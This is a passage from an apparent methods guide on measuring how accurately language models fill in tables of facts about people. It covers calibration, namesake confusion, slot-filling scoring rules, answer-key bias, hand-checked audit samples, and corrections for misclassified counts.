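ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each, about level with a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them. A user therefore can't correct every model by taking off the same number of points.

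In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked newer models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of the 97 answers it rated 90 or above and 65% of the 20 it rated in the 80s. Claude Fable 5's pattern is much more useful for a list, since a reviewer could check the lower-confidence answers first.

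When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among others, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more. But the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers, and provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

Calibration also depends on the task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, and it resolved 10% of them. Resolving a conjecture is very different from recalling a birth year, but the result is a reason not to rely on a calibration score from a different kind of question.

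### Good calibration overall, bad calibration for a group

Suppose the user of the invented list lowers the model's confidence figures until they average 0.67. The predicted total is now right, but the two groups below have very different accuracy despite having the same average confidence.

| Invented list | Answers | Average confidence | Predicted correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
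| Distinctive names | 600 | 0.67 | 402 | 462 (77%) |
| Common names | 250 | 0.67 | 168 | 108 (43%) |
| Everyone | 850 | 0.67 | 570 | 570 (67%) |

The prediction is 60 too low for one group and 60 too high for the other, so the errors cancel. A higher confidence cutoff might not help, because an answer about someone with a common name can have the same confidence as a much more reliable answer about someone else.

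A similar gap between confidence and accuracy can appear when subjects are less well known. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, cites work by Zhang and colleagues which found that errors increase as subjects become less popular but confidence doesn't fall in proportion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same pattern in product recommendations. For Amazon shoppers, the share of Mistral's recommendations that existed in the catalogue fell from 52% to 28% as the products the shoppers wanted became less popular. Claude's share fell from 50% to 40%. Average confidence hardly changed for either model. Filtering by stated confidence barely helped. Across 48 tests, it cut the rate of invented products by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of them it raised the rate.

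Models may also be overconfident on lists that cover many countries. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 1,064 questions drawn from local sources in 11 language groups. They report that models remained highly certain on unfamiliar cultural questions. This is a reason to make a separate reliability table for each group that matters, such as common names, little-known people or people from one country.

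### Why a namesake's facts look certain

Confusing two people with the same name is especially likely to produce confident errors, because the fact appears many times in the training data, but about someone else. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answer about where the Vienna lawyer Anna Weber studied, and there is a 40% chance that the Anna Weber on the list is the lawyer. The answer has about a 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% chance of being correct, but the model will report 95% if it doesn't account for the possibility that there are two people.

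Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied how famous names affect the answers of 22 open models. They wrote several versions of each multiple-choice question, varying how famous the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure option and 3% of the time when they chose a famous one, but their average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The design exaggerates the fall in accuracy because several versions set an obscure right answer against more famous wrong ones.

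A further test suggests that ignorance isn't the only cause. Five of the models first answered the questions without options. On the questions they got right, they then picked the correct option only 52% of the time when every wrong option was more famous.

A model asked the same question again can name the same wrong person. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer as the first. Samples of such an error agree perfectly, so no agreement cutoff can remove it. P(True) may not help either. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that P(True) ranked correct answers well but barely changed when researchers repeated the question. It changed mainly when they contradicted the model with a different answer.

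A second model can make the same mistake. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five models pairs of records about different historical people with identical names. Given only the names, every model failed on all five pairs.

One possible remedy is to ask the model for two confidence figures, one for whether it has the right person and one for whether the value is true of that person, and multiply them. None of these studies tested this, and the model could be just as overconfident about whether it has the right person.

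Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they know. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that small open models had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with differently worded, natural-sounding prompts. The models got 4% to 11% of the questions wrong. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. One of the measures was agreement among repeated answers.

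In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt also asked for truthful and accurate responses. High-certainty errors like this recurred across prompts more often than other errors did, so they weren't just noise. Filters based on certainty caught many errors overall but did much worse on the high-certainty ones. Since the models got the facts right under another prompt, rewording the question may catch some errors that repeating the same prompt would miss.

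### Recalibrating on a labelled sample

If the confidence figures rank answers well but are too high, the user can correct them with a sample of hand-checked answers. The simplest method replaces each figure with the percentage of checked answers given that figure that were right. In the invented list, 95% becomes 84%, 75% becomes 60% and 50% becomes 36%. The predicted total falls from 680 to 570 and the Brier score improves from 0.206 to 0.189, but the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers hasn't changed.

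Three other methods are common when the model uses many different figures.

- **Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds of every figure by one number. It needs few labels but can't move a figure of exactly 50%, which has log-odds of zero.
- **Platt scaling** fits two numbers, α and β, so that a raw score z becomes 1/(1 + e^−(αz + β)). It can shift all the figures up or down as well as stretch them.
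- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that never goes down as raw confidence rises. It assumes no particular curve but needs more labels, and Liu and colleagues used 2,000 cells.

Terven and colleagues built their simple filter with Platt scaling. On new questions from the trivia collection used to fit it, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189 and the AUROC stayed at 0.779. With a cutoff of 65%, 23% of the released answers were marked wrong on this collection, but 63% were marked wrong when the same correction was applied to a different one. Strict marking explains some of the 63%, but answers with an estimated chance of being correct above 65% should have been wrong less than 35% of the time.

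The invented list shows how a change in the people can cause this. Suppose the user applies the correction to another list, with 250 answers about people with distinctive names and 600 about people with common ones. If the average confidence is still 0.67, the user will still predict 570 right answers. But if accuracy within each group is also unchanged, only about 452 will be right. Correcting each group separately would have given the lower total, but it requires enough checked answers in both groups. With 50 checked answers from the common-name group, the estimate of 43% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

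The correction can also stop working when the model version changes. Simhi and colleagues found that about 20% of errors on known facts had a probability of 0.5 or higher in the basic version of Mistral 7B, and 0.9 or higher in the version trained to follow instructions. A cutoff chosen for the first version would let through many more errors from the second.

*Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models give better calibrated confidence when they can compare several questions in one prompt. This could help with a list, because a model asked about a famous senator and an unknown delegate together might give the less reliable answer a lower confidence. But answers can change with the rest of the batch, and confidence probably can too, so an answer about the same person could get 70% in one batch and 85% in another. The answers the user labels should therefore come from the same model, prompt,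 batch size and search settings as the final table, and the user should check a fresh sample whenever any of these changes.

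## Scoring a completed table against known answers

Stated penalties and calibration checks both rely on someone having marked answers right or wrong. Marking takes judgement even when the user has the true answers, because the user has to decide what counts as a match and which share to report. The same 1,000 answers on the invented list can score 29, 57 or 67.5.

### How slot filling was scored

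Researchers worked out rules for scoring such tables long before chatbots, in a task called slot filling. A program receives the name of a person or organisation and a fixed set of attributes, or slots, and searches a large collection of documents for the values. The best-known tests were the Knowledge Base Population evaluations at the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), run by NIST, the US standards agency. *Knowledge Base Population* (Ji and Grishman, 2011) describes the 2010 round, which had 26 attributes for people, 16 for organisations and about 1.8 million documents.

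Some attributes, such as date of birth, take a single value, while others, such as children, employers and schools attended, take a list. If the documents contained nothing about an attribute, the program had to answer NIL. NIL meant only that the documents didn't supply a value, though people often read it as "no value". It therefore covers both a "none" answer and a blank.

Human assessors gave each of the remaining answers one of four labels. The examples come from the assessors' handbook, *TAC KBP Slot Filling Assessment* (Ellis, 2012), and NIST's *Task Description for English Slot Filling at TAC-KBP 2014* (2014).

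| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The value is right and the cited text supports it | "Barack Hussein Obama" as Michelle Obama's spouse |
| Inexact | The value is incomplete or has extra words | "Obama", when the page also gives the full name |
| Redundant | The value repeats another answer in other words | "Bill Clinton" after "William Jefferson Clinton" |
| Wrong | The value is false, is the wrong kind of thing or lacks support | "his wife" in the spouse column |

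Inexact answers earned no credit. A true answer also counted as wrong if the cited document didn't support it, even when the assessor knew it was true. That rule suits a program meant to read documents, but a closed-book model has no document to cite, so a scorer has to judge whether its answers are true. For a table filled by search, it makes sense to report two scores, as NIST did in 2014: one for the value alone and one that also requires the right supporting text.

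The main score was F1, which counted each true value only once. If C is the number of distinct correct values, S the number of values the program gave (not counting NIL) and R the number of distinct values that exist, then

F1 = 2C / (S + R).

Suppose someone attended MIT, Leeds and Bristol, and a model lists MIT, Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Leeds and Oxford. Two distinct values are right, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 57%. The duplicate lowers precision as much as the false answer does. This scoring also discourages hedging. In NIST's example, a program that is 70% sure Bart's only sibling is Lisa and 30% sure it is Milhouse must pick one, because submitting both means Bart has two siblings.

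Under these rules, a correct NIL adds nothing to the score. A NIL where a value exists lowers recall, and inventing a value where NIL was right lowers precision. Entity linking, the evaluation's other task, required programs to match a name to a database entry and counted a correct NIL as a correct answer. Applying that rule to the invented list gives 59%, counting the 540 correct universities, the 30 correct "none" answers and 20 blanks for people who happen to have no degree. Those 20 blanks count as correct even though they meant "unknown" rather than "none".

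### Correct answers missing from the key

The programs did poorly by today's standards, and only one had an F1 above 30% in 2010. The human results are more useful now because they show how hard it is to make an answer key. People who searched the 2010 collection by hand found only 54% of the known answers, and about 70% of what they recorded was correct. *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation* (Surdeanu, 2013) reports human F1 scores of 81.4% for 2012 and 68.5% for 2013, when the rules were stricter and the questions harder.

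No hand-made key would be complete, so the organisers pooled the answers from every program with the human ones, and assessors judged them all. This works for programs in the pool. But if researchers later test a new program against the same key, any correct answer missing from the pool counts as wrong.

*Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population* (Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an answer key contains three true answers. A new system also gives three true answers, but one isn't in the key. Its precision should be 3/3 and its recall 3/4, because four true answers are now known. Scored against the key, it gets 2/3 for both.

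To measure the bias, the study rescored 70 sets of answers that 18 teams had submitted in 2015. Each team was treated as if it had not been in the pool, by deleting the answers that only that team had found. For the top 40 systems, the median loss was 15.5 points of F1 under the official rules and 2 points under a lenient version that ignored the supporting text. Even a 2-point loss was more than the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking.

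The proposed remedy is to draw a random sample of the new system's answers, have people check them, and reuse earlier checks where the systems' answers overlap. The reused checks need weights because they come from a sample of another system's answers. If an answer had probability q of entering that earlier sample but should have had probability p, its weight is p/q.

For example, suppose a new model gives 1,000 answers, and 800 match an old model's. A random check of the old model's answers covered 160 of the shared ones and found 120 right. The user then checks 100 of the 200 new answers and finds 40 right. Shared answers make up 80% of the table, so the correct estimate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. Pooling the checks would give 160 right out of 260, or 62%, which is too low because only 160 of the 260 checks were of shared answers.

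Chaganty and colleagues paid about $0.18 to check an answer that a system had already given and $1.60 to find one by annotating whole documents. They evaluated three systems for about $150 each. Estimating recall still required annotating some whole documents, because a sample of a system's own answers doesn't include the ones it missed.

Pooling bias matters less for a column such as date of birth, because if the key has the right date, any other date is wrong. The bias is a problem for columns with several true values and for people whose value the key lacks. Zhu and colleagues' pooled key for political careers has this problem. Anyone who tests a new model against such a key should look up each unmatched answer before marking it wrong.

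### The LM-KBC challenges

Singhania, Nguyen and Razniewski (2022) introduced the LM-KBC challenges in *LM-KBC*. Entrants get a set of subjects and attributes and have to extract the values from a language model. This is closer to filling a table closed-book than slot filling, which tests reading. According to Kalo, Nguyen and Razniewski (2024), the two main difficulties are that some attributes, such as place of death, may have no value, and others, such as employer, may have several.

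Entrants to the 2024 challenge also had to give an identifier for each answer, not just a name, according to the *Preface* (2024) to its proceedings. Scorers therefore don't have to decide whether two spellings refer to the same university, but a model can now give the right name with the wrong identifier. The challenge allowed only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and scored them by precision and recall. Neither measure shows whether an empty answer meant "none" or "I don't know".

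*LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth edition, which kept the same basic task. The latest edition is LM-KBC 2026. AKBC, a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically, lists papers that take opposite approaches to blanks. One uses "calibrated abstention" and another uses a "forced answer channel". Khalil and Mourad, whose paper placed third, argue that base models can recall facts better than versions trained to follow instructions.

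### Seven scores for one table

The table below scores the invented list in seven ways and compares it with a second invented model that names a university for everyone. That model is right about 600 of the 900 graduates, wrong about the other 300, and gives a false university for all 100 people without a degree.

| Measure | Calculation, first model | First model | Second model | Question it answers |
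|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all cells | 570/1,000 | 57% | 60% | How much of the table is right? |
| Committed answers right | 570/850 | 67% | 60% | If the model answered, how likely is it to be right? |
| Value precision | 540/800 | 67.5% | 60% | If the cell names a university, how likely is it to be right? |
| Value recall | 540/900 | 60% | 67% | How many graduates have the right university? |
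| F1 | 2 × 540/(800 + 900) | 63.5% | 63.2% | How good are precision and recall together? |
| Net score | 100 × (570 − 280)/1,000 | 29 | 20 | What is the table worth if one error cancels one correct answer? |
| Hallucination rate | 280/(280 + 150) | 65% | 100% | When the model isn't right, how often is it wrong instead of blank? |

Which model looks better depends on the measure. The second model has higher accuracy and recall but does worse on every other measure, though only slightly worse on F1.

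A journalist who will quote individual cells needs value precision. A historian who wants to find as many Leeds graduates as possible needs recall and can remove the false matches later. A researcher comparing universities needs both, preferably measured separately for each university, because a model that often guesses a famous university will have low precision for that university and low recall for the others.

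None of the seven figures quite suits a user who plans to look up every blank. If every search succeeds, the first model's table will be 72% correct, while the second model's will stay at 60% because it has no blanks to fill. Net score suits users for whom an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good; other users need a different penalty. The hallucination rate is useful for choosing a model but is a poor measure of the finished table.

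F1 is mainly a way to rank systems with one number, and it weights precision and recall equally whether or not the user does.

"Hallucination rate" has several other definitions. *Dreaming Up Authors* calculated three rates for lists of authors. Suppose a paper has four authors and a model names two of them and nobody else. Two of the rates are 50%, but the third is zero because it counts only lists that have both invented and missing names. The three rates barely differed in that study, with correlations of at least 0.98, probably because the prompt required names, and models that missed authors usually invented others. The rates would differ more in a table where the model may leave cells blank.

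### Leaving out people who have no value

In Ko-WideSearch, the Korean search benchmark, Jeong marks cells that truly have no value and excludes them from scoring. This avoids deciding what counts as a correct empty answer, but the benchmark can't detect when a model invents a value for such a cell.

On the invented list, this rule removes the 100 people without a degree. The first model's precision rises from 67.5% to 72%, because its 50 invented universities no longer count. It would have the same score if it had invented all 100 or none. The rule also reverses the ranking of the two models:

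| F1 on the invented list | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| Only the 900 with a degree | 65.5% | 66.7% |

Scoring the people without a value separately shows the difference between the models much more clearly than any F1 score does. The first model invented a university for 50% of these people, and the second did so for 100%.

### Deciding whether two answers match

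Exact matching of text is too strict, and looser matching soon accepts false answers.

| Answer key | Model's answer | Exact text | Same main words | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Leeds | Leeds University | No match | Match | Correct |
| University of York | York University | No match | Match | Wrong: one is in England, the other in Canada |
| University of Oxford | Magdalen College, Oxford | No match | Partial match | Correct, if the column asks for the university |
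| UMIST | University of Manchester | No match | No match | Depends on the rule for merged universities |
| 14 March 1962 | 1962 | No match | Partial match | Inexact |

Matching errors can easily be larger than a real difference between models. If exact matching rejected 40 of the first model's 540 correct universities because of their spelling, its F1 would fall from 63.5% to 58.8%. Listing each institution's accepted names under a single identifier prevents most of these errors. The user should also decide before scoring whether the name of a university that has since merged counts as a match for its successor.

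**Dates.** TAC wrote a missing part of a date as X, so "1985" became 1985-XX-XX and "May 4th" became XXXX-05-04. Jeong compares dates at the level of detail they share, so a bare year matches a full date in that year. This is reasonable when sources differ in detail, but in a date-of-birth column it gives full marks to a model that gives only the year. It is better to report separate scores for the year and the full date. If the answer key has only a year, the scorer can't confirm the day and month that a model adds.

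A column that seems to take one value may have more than one right answer. Ellis warned assessors about this for age and religion, where documents may disagree. Someone may also have two first degrees. If the column asks for one university, either should count, and if it asks for all of them, the scorer should treat the column as a list. The scorer also has to decide when two values count as different. Until 2012, TAC would have merged Mitt Romney's three posts as chief executive into one answer, "CEO". From 2013 it counted them separately because they were at different organisations.

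When the scorer pools all the values in a list column, someone with twelve past employers counts twelve times as much as someone with one. Scoring each person separately and then averaging gives everyone equal weight, but the scorer has to choose a score for people who have no values.

**Facts that change.** The simplest solution is to put a date in the column heading, such as "employer on 1 June 2026", and Jeong's questions do this for attributes that change. For a column that asks when something was true, Surdeanu describes a more detailed scheme. Each answer has four dates: the earliest and latest possible start, and the earliest and latest possible end. If each date is dᵢ years from the true one, the score is

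¼ × [1/(1 + d₁) + 1/(1 + d₂) + 1/(1 + d₃) + 1/(1 + d₄)].

If someone held a job from 2015 to 2020, a model that gives 2015 for both start dates, and 2021 and 2022 for the end dates, scores ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.71. A table with an "as of" date doesn't need this calculation, but the scorer should still mark an outdated value separately from one that was never true, because a newer source will fix only the outdated one.

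A value is wrong if it describes a namesake rather than the person on the list. To let scorers judge this, TAC supplied each name with a document that mentioned the intended person, and in 2014 it deliberately included ambiguous names such as Michael Jordan, shared by the basketball player and a machine learning professor at Berkeley. An answer key for a list of people also needs something that identifies each person, such as an employer's page or an ORCID. Without it, whoever compiled the key may have looked up the same namesake as the model, and the scorer will then mark the model's wrong answer as correct.

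### Rules or a language model as the judge

A scoring program can compare each value with the known answer using fixed rules or a language model. Jeong's program removes commas and units from numbers, so that "12,742 km" matches "12742", and compares names by the words they share. *Dreaming Up Authors* used rules that required the same surname and first initial, and also tested a language model as the scorer. The two methods gave error rates within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 96.9% of cases. The paper kept the rules because they were cheaper, gave the same result every time and didn't depend on the model under test.

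This is good evidence that rules are enough for author names in a standard format, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because two methods can share an error. For example, the rules would accept "Wen Zhang" for "Wei Zhang", which could matter in a field with many similar names.

A language model is a more useful judge of institutions, job titles and free text. It can match "the Big Apple" to New York City, which TAC's assessors could accept only if the document made the connection. But the judge may also use its background knowledge to score whether an answer seems true instead of whether it matches the key. If it has learned the same error about a person as the model it is judging, it may mark the wrong answer correct.

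Hiding the person's name from the judge can reduce this risk. The judge then gets only the column heading and the two values, and decides whether the values refer to the same thing. To keep costs down, rules can first settle the exact matches and the clear mismatches in dates and numbers. A language model can then judge the rest, and a person can check some of the pairs it accepted and some it rejected. The judge's version and instructions should stay the same when the user compares two tables.

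### Errors and gaps in the answer key

Reference data contains mistakes, and these distort low error rates the most. On the invented list, the model gave 198 committed answers about well-known people, and 190 were right. If the key is wrong for 3% of these people, the scorer will mark about six right answers wrong, and the apparent error rate will rise from 4% to 7%. The same flaw would be hard to notice in the little-known group, where more than half the answers are wrong anyway.

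Rechecking only the cells where the model and the answer key disagree can only raise the model's score, because it misses cells where both are wrong, such as when both copied the same mistaken web page. It is therefore better to recheck a random sample of the agreements too.

Databases also have large gaps. Freebase, a public database that held facts about 9 million people and things, contained only 5% of the answers in the 2010 TAC evaluation, according to Ji and Grishman. A scorer who takes a missing entry to mean that no value exists will mark correct answers as inventions.

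The gaps in the answer key aren't random either, since a user is most likely to have answers for well-known people. Suppose the key for the invented list covers all 200 well-known people, a random half of the 300 moderately documented ones, and nobody else. The model would score about 84% on those 350 people, compared with 57% on the whole list.

Adding more people of the same kind doesn't solve this, because a larger skewed sample mostly makes the wrong answer look more precise. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated a similar problem in users' ratings of chatbot replies by sampling rejected replies slightly too often. The error in the average persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

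### What to report at a minimum

Anyone who claims that a model is reliable on a list of people should publish at least the following.

1. **The people.** How many there are, where the list came from, and roughly how many are little known or have common names.
2. **The method.** The model and its version, the date, the full prompt, the number of people per prompt and whether the model could search.
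3. **The counts.** Correct values, wrong values, "none" answers and blanks, with separate rows for people who have a value and people who don't.
4. **The answer key.** Its source, its date, how its compilers identified each person, an estimate of its error rate, and how the scorer chose which cells to check.
5. **The matching rules.** How the scorer treated partial dates, alternative names, multiple values and outdated facts, and whether a program, a language model or a person made the decision.
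6. **A baseline.** How often a guess from the name or the most common value would be right.
7. **The breakdown.** Results by how well known the people are, and the number of errors that come from namesakes.

The counts matter most, because readers can use them to calculate whichever score they need. For the invented list, two rows of counts are enough, one for the people with a degree and one for those without. From these, readers can calculate all seven scores above and the 50% rate of invented universities. They can't calculate any of these from a statement that the model was "67% accurate", which could mean either the share of committed answers that were right or the second model's recall.

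## Checking a sample by hand and correcting the totals

Most people who ask a model to fill in a table have no answer key. They can still estimate the model's accuracy by checking a random sample of cells by hand. They can also use that sample to correct totals calculated from the whole table, such as the number of lobbyists at a conference.

### Drawing the sample

The audit sample should be drawn at random from the committed answers. Checking only the cells that look odd finds errors faster but gives no error rate for the table, and checking only the people who are easiest to look up overstates accuracy.

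Suppose the user of the invented list draws 200 of its 850 committed answers and finds that 134 are right. The estimated accuracy is 67%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 200) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The true figure probably lies between 60.5% and 73.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The 200 cells are nearly a quarter of the 850, so a standard adjustment for small populations cuts the margin to 5.7 points if the user cares only about this table.

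A stratified sample, which draws separately from each group, is usually better. Here the user uses half the checks on little-known people, because the answers about them are the least certain.

| Invented list | Committed answers | Checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 198 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Moderately documented | 280 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Little known | 372 | 100 | 46 | 46% |

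In total, 129 of the 200 answers are right, but 64.5% is too low an estimate because little-known people have half of the checks and only 44% of the answers. Weighting each group by its size in the table corrects this:

(198 × 0.95 + 280 × 0.75 + 372 × 0.46) / 850 = 67%.

The margin falls slightly, to 5.8 points. The bigger benefit is a usable figure for each group, such as 46% for little-known people, give or take 10 points. The user can also split each group by whether the name is common, since namesakes cause errors that fame alone doesn't predict. Thirty checks in each of the six resulting groups would use 180 of the 200.

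"None" answers need a separate check. A random sample of 200 answers from the invented list would include only about 12 of the 50 "None" answers, too few to show that 40% of them are wrong, so the user should check all 50.

Blanks also need a separate check to find out how many people have a value that the table is missing. If a checker looks up 50 of the 150 people with blanks and finds a degree for 43, about 129 of the 150 are graduates.

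For every cell, the checker should record the true value, its source and the likely cause of any error. Marking cells only as right or wrong gives the error rate, but for some of the corrections below the user also needs the share of errors that come from namesakes.

### Whole batches, whole rows and samples with no errors

The 6.5-point margin assumes that the user drew each cell separately. Checking eight complete batches of 25 also covers 200 cells, but errors in a batch can occur together, for example when a skipped name shifts the answers after it. So 25 cells from one batch provide less information than 25 from across the table.

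The design effect measures the loss. With m cells in each batch,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if cells in the same batch are no more alike than cells in different batches, and 1 if every batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Even a small ρ matters when batches are large. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the 200 cells give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √2.2, to about 9.7 points. Eight batches are also too few to estimate reliably how much batches differ. Using 2.36 in place of 1.96 allows for this and widens the margin to 11.7 points. Drawing the 200 cells individually from all 40 batches avoids the problem.

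Checking whole rows similarly reduces the information each cell provides, but it can still be worthwhile. Once a checker has found a good biography, checking four more attributes takes little extra time. Suppose the user checks five attributes for each of 40 people, and ρ is 0.5 because confusion with a namesake tends to make the whole row wrong. The design effect is 3, so the 200 cells provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. But 67 independent cells would require researching about 67 people, so checking 40 whole rows may be less work.

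A table can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. If 3% of cells were wrong, 100 random checks would find no errors 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% of the time. A clean sample of 100 is therefore consistent with an error rate of about 3%, or 120 wrong cells in a table of 4,000. As a rule of thumb, n checks without an error rule out rates above 3/n, so it takes 300 clean checks to claim that fewer than 1% of cells are wrong.

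### When the checkers are wrong

People who look up biographical facts often disagree. Zhu and colleagues cite a dataset of cabinet ministers in 141 countries by Nyrup and colleagues (2025), which more than 30 research assistants compiled over several years. Agreement between coders was around 0.80, and below 0.70 for some attributes.

If each coder is right with probability a, and two coders never make the same mistake, they agree with probability a², so 80% agreement means each is right about 89% of the time. A checker that accurate would wrongly reject 11% of the model's correct answers and estimate the model's accuracy at 0.67 × 0.89 = 60% instead of 67%. That bias is larger than the sampling margin, and checking more cells doesn't reduce it. The bias should be smaller for dates of birth than for attributes that take judgement, such as a person's main occupation.

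High agreement can also mislead when one answer is very common. If two checkers each call a random 5% of people lobbyists, they agree 90.5% of the time without knowing anything. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For that column, 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.37.

Zhu and colleagues used a model to judge claims about Chinese officials, then had two research assistants review 500 of its judgements, ten for each of 50 officials. The review found 94% agreement. The researchers also used it to identify systematic mistakes, then rewrote the prompts and reran the affected cases. This is a sensible use of an audit, but the 94% applies to the judgements before these changes. Measuring the accuracy of the revised judgements would require a new sample.

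A more serious problem arises when the checker uses the same source as the model, as the human coders did in Zhu and colleagues' test of extraction. Any mistake in that source could then pass as correct.

When the model filled in the invented list by searching the web, 128 of its 896 committed answers were wrong, and 80 of those errors described a different person with the same name. A checker who opens only the pages the model cited could approve all 80, because those pages support the values. The measured error rate would then be 5% instead of 14%.

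The checker should start from the identifying details on the user's list, look up each person's attribute before seeing the model's answer, and use a source that the model didn't cite. A second checker can recheck a quarter of the sample, and a third can settle disagreements.

The checkers won't be able to settle every cell. Suppose they settle 180 of the 200 and find 126 right, which is 70%. The other 20 probably belong to people who have had little written about them, so leaving them out makes the table look more accurate than it is. Accuracy across all 200 is 63% if those 20 are all wrong and 73% if they are all right, and the user should report both figures.

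### Correcting a count

A table can be accurate in most cells and still give a badly wrong total. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 people on the invented list are lobbyists, and the model flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and 4% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

| Invented list | Flagged as a lobbyist | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not a lobbyist | 38 | 912 | 950 |
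| Everyone | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 957 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 96%, but it flags 83 as lobbyists when there are only 50, an overcount of two thirds. Only 45 of the 83 are lobbyists. The low false-positive rate still produces the other 38 because it applies to the 950 people who aren't lobbyists.

If the user knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true share. With θ for the true share and p for the flagged share,

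p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 5%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers and adds a method for choosing which answers to check by hand, which narrows the confidence interval.

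The correction fixes the total but doesn't change any individual's entry. The formula would give the same 5% whichever 83 people the model had flagged, so it can't be used to identify the 38 wrongly flagged people or the five missed lobbyists. Each flagged person still has only a 54% chance of being a lobbyist, so a journalist could publish the corrected share but would have to check each person before naming them as a lobbyist.

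In practice the user has to estimate the error rates, and for a rare attribute the corrected share is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. A random sample of 200 people would contain about 190 who aren't lobbyists, so the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the user estimated it at 5.4% instead of 4%, the corrected share of lobbyists would be 3.4%, while an estimate of 2.6% would give 6.5%. Any estimate above 8.3% would make the corrected number of lobbyists negative.

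*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a real example of the correction. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs, written by different reviewers of a scientific paper, were similar. They compared its answers with known labels for 164 pairs. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). With only three false positives in 94, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

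To include this uncertainty in the results, the researchers recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time redrawing the error rates and the 82 papers. They redrew whole papers because pairs from one paper aren't independent, the same problem that arises when auditing whole batches. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity minus false-positive rate, is called Youden's J. It is 0.86 for the lobbyists, 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags people with and without the attribute equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with any corrected figure. It cites work in epidemiology by Greiner (2003), which found that a corrected estimate can be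 further from the truth on average than the raw one. If J is low, the user needs a better model or prompt before any correction is worth making.

### Error rates that differ between groups

A correction that works for the whole list can fail for parts of it. Suppose the invented list has two groups of 500 people, and 5% of each group are lobbyists. The model's sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 2% in group A and 6% in group B, so the average is still 4%.

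| Invented list | True share | Flagged | Corrected with the average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Group B | 5% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Everyone | 5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The overall figure is right, but group B appears to have more than twice as many lobbyists as group A. Epidemiologists call it differential misclassification when error rates differ between groups. Such errors can shrink a real gap, widen it, reverse it or create one where none exists. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the flagged shares differ by J times the true difference, so errors can only shrink a real gap.

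Fiedler found in real data that correcting two models' scores with a single set of error rates produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The two models had answered biology questions from a standard test, and another model, Mistral Large, had graded them. The grader's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. The same reversal could happen if a user measures error rates on one model's table, or one country's delegates, and applies them to another.

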